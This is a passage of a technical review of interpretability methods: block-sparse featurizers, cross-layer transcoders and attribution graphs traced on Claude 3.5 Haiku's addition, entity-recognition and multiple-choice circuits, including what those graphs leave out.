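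A block-sparse featurizer builds the groups into the dictionary by making each unit a block of several directions. A block's activation is a small vector of coordinates. On each input, the featurizer keeps the blocks whose vectors have the largest norms and sets the others to zero. The norm shows how strongly the feature is present, and the position within the block shows its value. Ideally, one block would replace the ten character-count latents, and a label such as "characters in the line" would come with a coordinate for the count.

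In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested three versions on synthetic data made of lines and curves. The best-matching block recovered 93–97% of the variance in each feature on average, compared with about 53% for a standard SAE. In InceptionV1, an image classifier in which different neurons detect curves at different angles, a single block covered every angle. Blocks trained on another image model, DINOv3, used about three dimensions on average, even when they could use up to 16.

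Blocks can also split or mix features. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) made synthetic data with 128 features and found an average recovery of 0.77 for blocks and 0.36 for single SAE latents. Even with exactly as many blocks as features, some features were split between two blocks. A new rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered curves from 0.77 to 0.90. In real image models, most features were spread over several blocks, so ablating one block was often not enough. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses marked objects in images to guide the grouping, because blocks that could represent a whole concept don't always learn to.

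Most of this evidence comes from image models, although *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends the method to models that control robots. It is still unclear whether blocks would find the character count in a language model without help.

### Why single latents are still useful

The label "35–55 characters" correctly describes a latent's part of the curve, and that is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a line has just begun. Gurnee and colleagues also found that dictionaries of three different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, so these latents are not arbitrary products of one training run. Some ranges were split among several latents, though. Of three latents that fired at about 20–45 characters, one fired for lines of any width, one fired more for wide lines, and one fired more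 for lines that were almost full.

The researchers also used the latents to find the curves. They had first tried to study line breaking with probes and interventions alone, but made little progress because they didn't know that the model stored the line width separately from the current count, or that it stored the width only at newlines. They discovered both quantities through the latents. But when they read the texts that activated each latent, dozens of latents seemed to be vaguely about newlines, and the researchers could tell these apart only after measuring their activity on text with known line widths.

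## Adding 36 and 59: what a feature graph shows that a label does not

In the line-breaking study, researchers had to choose probes and interventions for one task. An attribution graph automates part of that work for any single prompt. It records which latents were active, which earlier latents activated them and how much each one contributed to the answer. Labels mostly describe when a latent fires, so a graph can distinguish two latents that seem to need the same label. Arithmetic is a good example because anyone can check what each latent should do. The main example here is Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "calc: 36+59=" with 95.

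### From neuron circuits to cross-layer transcoders

In 2020, Olah and colleagues described circuits in image models as small sets of neurons or directions joined by weights. Polysemantic neurons made many of these circuits hard to read. In 2024, Marks and colleagues built "sparse feature circuits" from SAE latents instead, but they had to estimate how much one latent affected another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* replaced these estimates with connections that an analyst can calculate directly. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended that method with a new kind of dictionary, the cross-layer transcoder.

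A layer of a language model usually has two sublayers. One contains the attention heads, and the other, called an MLP, uses neurons to process each token separately. Both add their output to a running total of activations, which all later layers read. A latent in an ordinary transcoder reads this total at one layer and writes to the output of that layer's MLP. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder also reads at one layer, but it writes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, with a separate direction for each. For layer 3, the equations are

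a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the running total at layer 3, E₃ is the encoder, and a₃ lists the strengths of the layer's latents. The matrix D₁₃ holds the directions that layer 1 latents write to layer 3, and ŷ₃ is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

Training minimises the squared error of these estimates, summed over all layers, plus the penalty

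λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the strength of latent i, dᵢ is all of its decoder directions joined into one long vector, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a latent that is already strongly active costs little more if it becomes stronger.

Latents in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers, which shortens the paths in the graph. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder represented the whole path with latents in layer 1. The average path from the prompt to the output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

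Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 10 million latents for a small 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Haiku. The largest Haiku dictionary had an L0 of 235.

### Making the effects add up

Replacing every MLP with the cross-layer transcoder gives a "replacement model", whose latents people can interpret. But small errors in early layers affect later ones, so its output often differs from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for a single prompt. It adds back the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder missed, as a fixed amount. These amounts appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

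The researchers also freeze two things at the values they had on the original prompt. One is the attention pattern, which sets how much each token takes from each earlier token. The other is the set of numbers by which the model divides its activations to keep them at a similar scale. With both frozen, everything that happens between two latents is multiplication and addition. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. (The next section covers what the graph misses when attention itself is important, or when one latent keeps another silent.)

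The edge from a source latent s to a target latent t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's strength on this prompt. The weight w(s→t) adds up every route from the directions that s writes to the direction that t reads, including routes through the frozen attention. A target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

Suppose a latent for "ends in 6" is active at strength 4 and has a weight of 0.5 to a "6 + 9" latent, which gives an edge of 2.0. A latent for "ends in 9" is active at 3 with a weight of 0.6, which gives an edge of 1.8, and an error node adds 0.2. The total is 4.0. If the threshold is 3, the "6 + 9" latent fires at strength 4. Removing the "ends in 6" latent would halve the input to 2.0, which is below the threshold, so the "6 + 9" latent would not fire at all. The edges therefore divide a latent's input exactly among its sources, but they don't measure the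 effect of removing one.

### Pruning and supernodes

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges entering each node and rescale them to add up to 1. In the example, the "ends in 6" latent has a share of 0.5. If the "6 + 9" latent then has a share of 0.4 in the input of a later latent, the path through both has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With all the shares in a matrix A, the total strength of the paths between every pair of nodes is

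A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles, so researchers group latents by hand into supernodes. In one example, the 18-layer model completes the made-up title "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. For this prompt, only the initial D matters, and all three feed the same later latents, so the researchers group them into one supernode.

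A latent's role in a graph can have little to do with the texts that activate it most strongly. When the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one of the active latents in the "Michael Jordan" group is one that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on this prompt. An analyst who labelled it from its top texts would probably call it "synergy" and then ignore it in this graph.

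The grouping is a matter of judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering latents automatically by their directions or their edges, but no single method produced all the groups they needed. The same latent may also belong in different groups on different prompts.

### Three paths to 95

The researchers ran all 10,000 addition problems from 0+0 to 99+99, so they didn't have to rely on samples of text. They plotted how strongly each latent fired at the "=" sign, and these plots completely describe a latent's behaviour on two-digit addition.

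In the graph for 36+59, one path works out the last digit of the answer and two others estimate its size, one roughly and one more precisely. The main groups of latents are:

| Stage | Last digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| properties of each number | "ends in 6", "ends in 9" | "about 30", "about 59" |
| combinations of the two | "6 + 9" | pairs of approximate values |
| properties of the sum | "ends in 5" | "about 92" |

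The last-digit and size paths meet in latents for sums ending in 95, which raise the score of the answer.

"Ends in 5" and "about 92" give the answer only when combined. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the size paths narrow the sum to 88–97, the last digit identifies it as 95. The estimate of 92 is three too low, but this doesn't change the result as long as the correct answer is within the range.

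Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting each group's activity to the negative of its original value and measuring how the other groups and the answer changed. Suppressing the last-digit latents for either number also suppressed "6 + 9", "ends in 5" and the latents for 95, but left the size estimate of 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate-size latents for either number weakened the size path but did not affect the last-digit path.

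Suppressing the "ends in 6" latents made Haiku confidently answer 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as though the model had used the 9 twice. If so, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91, which suggests that the match with 9 + 9 may be a coincidence. Both answers kept the correct tens digit, which supports the claim that a separate path handles size.

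Suppressing the "6 + 9" latents spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, and suppressing the latents for 95 spread them more widely. Setting latents to zero was often not enough to change an answer, so the researchers had to push them below zero. They suspect the latents capture only part of the mechanism.

### Why no latent can add in one step

The "6 + 9" latents are a necessary step towards "ends in 5". A latent cannot detect a sum directly from the two numbers because of what Ameisen and colleagues call the parallelogram constraint.

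The contributions of the two numbers add up in a latent's input. For the problem x + y, the input is therefore

input(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c

where u(x) depends only on the first number, v(y) depends only on the second, and c is a constant. Consider a latent that is meant to fire whenever the sum is 5. It has to fire for 1+4 and 2+3. Adding up the inputs for these two problems gives

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) + 2c

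Swapping the second numbers gives 1+3 and 2+4, whose inputs contain exactly the same terms:

input(1, 3) + input(2, 4) = u(1) + v(3) + u(2) + v(4) + 2c

If the latent fires for 1+4 and 2+3, its input is above the threshold for both, so the two inputs total more than twice the threshold. Its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4 have the same total, so at least one of them must also be above the threshold. The latent therefore also fires for a sum of 4 or 6, so "the sum is 5" cannot be the right label.

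A "6 + 9" latent avoids this problem because it needs only one combination of last digits. Let u be 1 if one number ends in 6 and v be 1 if the other ends in 9, with each 0 otherwise. If the latent fires when u + v exceeds 1.5, it fires only when both digits are present. In a later layer, an "ends in 5" latent can add up the outputs of ten such latents: 0+5, 1+4, 2+3 and so on up to 9+6. Ameisen and colleagues found that latents for answers ending in 5 do receive input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" latents.

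The size paths need an intermediate step for the same reason. The problems 40+52 and 60+32 both come to 92, but swapping their second numbers gives 40+32, which is 72, and 60+52, which is 112. A latent that read the two numbers directly and fired on both of the original problems would also fire on at least one of the swapped ones, so it couldn't detect "about 92" in one step. It could detect "more than 90", which only needs a threshold on the total.

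The constraint also applies to the model's own neurons, which apply a nonlinear function to a sum of inputs. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, but that step doesn't have to be a table of digit pairs. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), an overview by researchers from several organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen warn that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes into separate latents, because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry. The table may be a fragmented view of a smoother calculation, like the ten latents that covered one curve of character counts in the previous section.

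Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts largely compatible, since the helix also combines information about size with information about remainders. But some important latents, such as one for numbers starting with 95, aren't well described by repeating waves.

### The latent that seemed to mean "ends in 5"

Before making the plots, Ameisen and colleagues labelled the latents from examples of text. They mislabelled one "6 + 9" latent as a latent for sums ending in 5, because of what came next in the texts where it fired. Adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 always gives an answer ending in 5, so both labels fit every one of those texts.

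A "sum ends in 5" latent would also fire on 27+48, which equals 75, but a "6 + 9" latent wouldn't. Of the 10,000 problems, 1,000 have a sum ending in 5, and they form diagonal stripes in the plot. Only 100 have a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9, and these form a grid of separate points, so the plots made the mistake obvious.

The correct label is also more useful. Suppressing a "sum ends in 5" latent should affect the model's answer to 27+48, but suppressing a "6 + 9" latent should not. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the latent also fires on text that doesn't look like a sum, such as when Haiku works out the year of a citation or a value in a spreadsheet. A reader who didn't know about the arithmetic would see little in common among these texts.

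The researchers made other mistakes with text examples. They had trouble telling apart latents for approximate sizes, and sometimes couldn't tell whether a latent responded to only a few numbers or whether those numbers were just common in their texts. They expect labelling to be much harder for subjects like refusals, where nobody can list every possible input.

People also find patterns too easily. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which annotators looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of the language model BERT. They found a pattern in 80% of these sets, but also in 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Finding a pattern in a coordinate's top sentences was therefore no evidence that the model used that coordinate.

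Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* found similar disagreements in GPT-2 Small. The prompts had the form "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer is larger than 11. In ordinary text, the most influential latent for one of the answers fired just before the later dates in a list, which suggests the label "a later year follows". But its direct effect was mostly to promote numbers above 60, whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another latent, ranked 14th of 137, promoted small numbers, which is wrong for this task. Goodfire suggests that measuring a latent's effect in isolation may miss how it works together with others, but the cause is unclear.

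### Twelve prompts and no "during" latent

A label can also be too general. Researchers often label a late-layer latent by the word it promotes, such as "say 'during'". Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them, only latents that were active on some. Latents in larger dictionaries tended to be more specific.

The label "say 'during'" can correctly describe what a latent writes without describing when it fires. Ablating one of these latents to stop the model from using the word would work on some prompts at most. This is the feature splitting described in the section on "short". Grouping the latents into a supernode compensates for this on a single prompt, but the next prompt may use different members of the group, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

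Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Ameisen and colleagues could go beyond single examples of addition only because they could run the model on every problem.

### How far to trust a graph

The strictest test replaces every MLP with the dictionary and leaves out the error nodes. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set included only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which excludes the easiest cases. In Goodfire's own test, its dictionary for GPT-2 Small reached 59%.

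Error nodes make the graph match the model's output exactly, but they leave part of the computation unexplained. In graphs from the 10-million-latent dictionary, 61% of the prompt's influence on the output passed only through latents, and the rest passed through at least one error node. With ordinary transcoders of the same total size, 37% passed only through latents. In one example, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

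To test the edges, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later latents. The Spearman correlation between these effects and the influence predicted from the graphs was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the pairs of latents had the same order on both measures. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which latents affect which others.

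The local replacement model matches the original model less reliably across more layers. The researchers made the same changes in both models and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The gap grew with each layer, and the errors were worse in the size of the effects than in their direction.

Some of the successful interventions are also weaker evidence than they appear. With attention frozen, changing a latent will almost certainly have the direct effects shown in the graph, because the experiment and the graph use the same weights. If A activates B and B activates C, a better test is whether suppressing A also changes C and the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, consider effects on the output the most important kind of validation. By that standard, the answers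 98 and 91 are better evidence for separate paths than the fall in "6 + 9" activity.

Lindsey and colleagues also selected which examples to publish. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Skipped steps

A cross-layer transcoder can also match every output and still misrepresent how the model produced it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that their training encourages this. The paper's example is a small network, built by hand, that computes

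(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The first layer works out the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer checks whether both are true.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but it used eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these latents each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. The resulting graph shows a one-step lookup table, although the network takes two steps. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately on each layer, kept both steps.

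The penalty helps to explain why, because it depends on the length of all of a latent's decoder directions joined into one vector. If a latent writes a direction of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has a length of √4 = 2. Four separate latents, each writing a direction of length 1 to one layer, have a total length of 4. The penalty for the single latent is between a quarter and a half of the penalty for four equally strong ones, depending on how far the tanh function has levelled off. Once an early latent is active, using it to write the results of later steps therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new latents to represent them.

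The evidence from language models is less direct. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. But *The Circuits Research Landscape* describes cross-layer transcoders in which activity generally rose through the layers and dropped only near the end. The concentration in the first layer may therefore depend on how researchers train the transcoder.

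The two kinds of dictionary, ordinary and cross-layer transcoders, can also lead to different explanations of the same prediction. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. With ordinary transcoders, the graph showed one group of latents for forms of the word "sell" and another for lists of present-tense verbs. The second group also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing it changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The graph from a cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent of this group and made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

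The interventions show that the verb latents affect the model, so a graph that omits them is incomplete. The interventions don't show how much the model relies on memory. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the model's true circuit, and that some intermediate steps could be artifacts of the ordinary transcoders. Different groups also trained the two dictionaries, so other differences in training may matter.

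One reader of the original post also objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, which the toy example did not test. The researchers had suggested penalising the length of each layer's direction separately, which would remove the discount. Another reader had tried this on Qwen 3 and seen little change in how activity was spread across layers.

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed that the cross-layer graph might skip steps in the Copenhagen example. With ordinary transcoders, latents for Copenhagen activated latents for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The shorter cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. The addition graph keeps the intermediate latents, but its "6 + 9" latents also directly promote answers ending in 5, bypassing the "ends in 5" latents. That direct link may be part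 of the model's own computation or a shortcut in the dictionary.

Ordinary transcoders avoid the discount, but their graphs have longer paths and more influence passes through error nodes. Some newer work uses them anyway, including *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the same edge formula to a model that also takes images.

### Labelling graphs automatically

Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini instead. The model describes each latent from five texts that activate it and from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It sorts the 50 most influential latents into supernodes, assigns the rest in batches, and then merges or removes supernodes. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40–80 latents and 60 cents for one with about 585.

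Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick which of ten latents belonged to it. It succeeded 81–83% of the time for automatic groups similar in size to the human ones, and 67% for the human groups. In a second test, which used texts instead of latents, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

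They also tried 100 questions with a hidden intermediate step. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas before it can answer Austin. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate place in 97 cases. The correct answer became less likely when they suppressed that group and more likely when they amplified it.

But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure. The pipeline does not use each latent's location in the model or its connections to other latents. It relies mainly on the kind of text examples that had made a "6 + 9" feature look like an "ends in 5" feature.

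## An unknown name and a multiple-choice question: interactions missing from the graph

An attribution graph contains only latents that were active on the prompt, so it omits any latent that others have silenced. It also treats the model's attention patterns as fixed, so it doesn't show why an attention head attended to one token and not another. Two simple questions put to Claude 3.5 Haiku show how much the graph can leave out.

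### Why Haiku won't guess Michael Batkin's sport

Michael Batkin is an invented person. When Haiku continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it outputs "Pickleball", a reasonable guess for a text predictor. When a user asks the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball".

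Lindsey and colleagues traced the first word of the apology and found two competing paths. In the weaker one, latents for sports promoted the names of sports. The stronger one ran through "can't answer" latents, which fire when the assistant questions a premise or says it lacks information. These latents are active by default because they get much of their input from latents that fire on almost any conversation between a user and the assistant. "Unknown name" latents activate them further, and also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

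Haiku therefore declines to answer unless something overrides that default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, latents specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" latents, which have negative connections to the "can't answer" latents and keep them inactive or weakly active.

Suppose the conversation format adds 5 to the input of a "can't answer" latent with a threshold of 2. A "known answer" latent, active at strength 3, connects to it with a weight of −1.5. The total input is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, so the "can't answer" latent doesn't fire. The default graph leaves out this inactive latent and the −4.5 edge that kept it from firing. A reader would see Jordan latents leading to "Basketball" and no sign that Haiku had nearly declined.

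The label "unknown name" correctly describes the texts on which those latents fire, but their connections suggest something closer to "a name, unless Haiku recognises it". The "starts with S" latent had a similar exception for "short", but that gap came from how the SAE was trained. Here, intervening on the suppressing latents changes Haiku's answers.

### Finding latents that did not fire

An analyst who suspects that an inactive latent matters can add it to the graph and trace its inputs. But almost all latents are inactive on any given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search with contrastive pairs, which are prompts that differ in one relevant respect, such as a known and an unknown name. They looked for latents that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. The "can't answer" latents stand out because they are active for Batkin and weaker or inactive for Jordan.

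Comparing two prompts requires a good guess about what to vary, which gives up part of the appeal of attribution graphs, since an analyst can explore them without a hypothesis. It also misses any latent that is inactive on both prompts. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a search that works on a single prompt by ablating active latents and listing the inactive ones that are only "one ablation away" from firing. In the example, ablating the "known answer" latent would raise the total from 0.5 to 5 and reveal the "can't answer" latent. But if two latents each suppressed that latent enough to keep it inactive, ablating only one of them would not reveal it.

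Virtual weights, the fixed connections between latents, might seem to avoid the problem because they don't depend on which latents a prompt activates. But many of these weights are meaningless side effects of overlapping directions, and a tempting way to filter them out is to keep only connections between latents that often fire together. That filter would discard the most effective inhibitory connections. If one latent always silences another, the two never fire together, however large the weight between them. (The section on ACETYLCHOLINE covers such filters.)

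### When suppression misfires

When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" and "known entity" latents on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" latents on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which fit the instruction to answer in one word.

The same circuit helps explain a mistake that Haiku makes without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" latents from the Jordan question were weakly active and inhibited the "can't answer" latents. Inhibiting the "known answer" and "known entity" latents strongly enough made Haiku decline to name a paper.

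Without any intervention, Haiku also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. None of the "known answer" latents was active. Activating them made Haiku invent an answer.

The label "known answer" fits the Jordan question, where the name is familiar and Haiku can recall the fact. In the Karpathy question, the name was familiar but Haiku couldn't recall a correct paper, and some of these latents fired anyway. They may respond partly to familiarity. Anyone who treated their activity, or the inactivity of "can't answer", as evidence that Haiku can recall an answer would be misled when only the name is familiar, which is when a check is most useful.

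Activating the "unknown name" latents on the Jordan question did not make Haiku decline, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the latents' normal activity to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Evidence from other models

The study of Haiku built on *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found SAE latents for known and unknown entities that affected whether a chat model declined to answer. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested two of these latents in Gemma 2 2B at more natural strengths. Steering the unknown-entity latent as in the original work raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. But setting it near the top of its normal range, at the entity's last token only, raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin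 of error. Setting it at that same token to the value the original steering reached raised the share by 12 points.

Che and Li also copied each latent's value from a question about an unknown entity into a matched question about a known one. This reproduced 12% of the natural difference in declining for the unknown-entity latent and 5% for the known-entity latent, and neither effect was clearly different from zero. Natural-sized edits can work, since a similar edit along a separate direction for refusing instructions raised refusals by 29 points.

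These results show that an intervention at an extreme strength is weak evidence about what a latent normally does. They don't refute the Haiku circuit, which involves groups of latents in a different model. Some of the signal also seems to lie outside these two latents. Che and Li fitted a single direction to the average difference between known and unknown entities. Giving unknown entities the values of known ones along that direction removed 61% of the natural difference in Gemma.

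The default can differ between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. It declined 147, all about events after its training data ended, and answered 402 incorrectly. Kazei found SAE latents that marked the refusals but none that marked the made-up answers, and concluded that this model answers by default. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the recent questions that it failed to answer correctly, so Kazei groups it with Haiku, although this comparison is based on Llama's behaviour, not a traced circuit. Kazei suspects that training after the initial text-prediction stage sets the default. In Qwen, then, a refusal latent may be inactive because nothing has triggered it, and an analyst who looked for something suppressing it could find nothing.

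Ferrando and colleagues also reported that their latents disrupt the attention of later heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. A graph with frozen attention would not show this effect either.

### How pairs of latents decide where a head looks

Haiku also correctly chose B when asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the attribution graph, a latent for text following "(B)" promoted the answer "B". This explains how the letter reached the output, but not why Haiku copied that letter instead of another, since all three options have the same format.

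The choice depends on attention, and so on how well the current token's query vector matches each candidate's key vector. Let x be the activation at the current token and y the activation at a candidate token. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, the candidate's score is

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ W_QK y, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

Now write each activation as a sum of latent directions, with strengths aᵢ at the current token and bⱼ at the candidate. Leaving out constants and reconstruction errors, this gives

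score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ)

The formula is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each side when the other is held fixed. Each term corresponds to a pair of latents, one on the query side and one on the key side, and is zero if either latent is inactive.

Suppose two latents are active at the end of the question: "about to answer" at strength 2 and "asks for a year" at strength 1. On all three options, a "year" latent is active at strength 2. Only 1945 also has a "correct answer" latent, at strength 1. The head's weights for the four pairs are:

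| Query side | "correct answer" | "year" |
|---|---|---|
| "about to answer" | 1.5 | 0 |
| "asks for a year" | 0 | 0.5 |

The score for 1945 is 2 × 1 × 1.5 + 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 4. The other two options each score 1, which comes from the second term. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares of attention by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the total. Among these three options, 1945 gets 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 2.7) = 91%.

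Ablating either "about to answer" or "correct answer" would lower the score for 1945 to 1, so each option would get a third of the attention. The interaction formula from the first section gives 4 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 3, which is the pair's whole contribution, because neither latent affects this score without the other. An attribution graph treats the 91% as a constant inside the edge from "B" to the answer, so no edge shows that this pair produced it.

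### Attributing attention to pairs

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added this calculation to attribution graphs. For each edge, they measured how much each attention head contributed, then listed the pairs of latents that contributed most to that head's score. Because the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two latents, they trained an SAE at every layer and traced one layer at a time. The drawback is that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so those edges may hold only for the prompt being studied.

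On the World War II question, the important heads matched "correct answer" latents on the key side with query-side latents for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. A constant on the query side also made the heads attend to correct answers in general. The researchers tested this explanation by weakening the "correct answer" latents on option B and adding them to A or C, and the results supported it. They could partly trace the "correct answer" latents back to latents for 1945 and the end of the war, but error nodes hid the rest.

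A second example shows why labels for single latents are not enough. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found a set of attention heads whose scores rise when the colour suits the object, as with "yellow" and "banana", and fall when it doesn't, as with "red" and "banana". A second set does the reverse. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The judgement depends on the combination of "banana" and "yellow", and neither has a label about truth.

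The same heads help to check sums. For "18+5=23?", they matched a latent for numbers five apart with a latent for "5", and the researchers saw no clear evidence that Haiku had first calculated the answer. Haiku used different paths to produce 95 from 36+59, so we may learn little about how the model checks a sum from a graph of how it solves one.

### What a head does on other text

A pair of latents can explain a head's attention on one prompt without describing what the head does in general. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined the answer-selection head on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples where it was most active. It seems to attend to whatever content is about to become relevant, such as the correct sentiment label or the next speaker in a dialogue. The latents for these cases are nearly perpendicular in the model's activations,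 but the head's key weights map them close together. The researchers' best guess is that the head has a single general function, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

Another head reverses the sign of the similarity between directions. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. A country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of +0.17 in the model's activations, but −0.47 after the head's query and key weights are applied. Judging the interaction by similarity in the activations would therefore give the wrong sign.

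Other researchers have started to look for groups of pairs. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space in which queries and keys meet into a few interpretable parts, including some for categories of meaning and some for binding, which links items that belong together. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe a public tool for Qwen3-1.7B in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The tool's graphs include units for attention and list the pairs of latents that explain where each unit attends.

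### What the pairs still leave out

With 200 query latents and 200 key latents active, a single head has 40,000 pairs of latents for every pair of tokens. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tried to reduce this number by training a dictionary in which each query latent interacts with only one key latent. The dictionary could not reproduce the heads' attention accurately with a reasonable number of active latents. They suspect that many attention behaviours need several dimensions on both the query and key sides, in which case no short list of pairs would describe them fully.

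One behaviour may also be spread over several heads. Kamath and colleagues edited the latents that let Haiku repeat the name "Aunt Sally" from earlier in a text, and had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads to stop the repetition. When they froze the attention of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, probably because later heads otherwise compensate. Ablating a pair of latents in one head can therefore have little effect even if that pair normally matters.

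Explaining a token's score also doesn't fully explain its attention, because softmax makes each token's attention depend on the other tokens' scores. In the example, 1945 gets 91% of the attention with a score of 4, but it would get only a third if 1776 and 1865 also scored 4. The explanation therefore has to include why those two options scored low. The reason could be a missing "correct answer" latent or a pair with a negative weight. Kamath and colleagues' method calculates the negative terms for every token, but an analyst still has to find the important ones by hand.

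## "Starbucks" and shared neurons: when two features together differ from their sum

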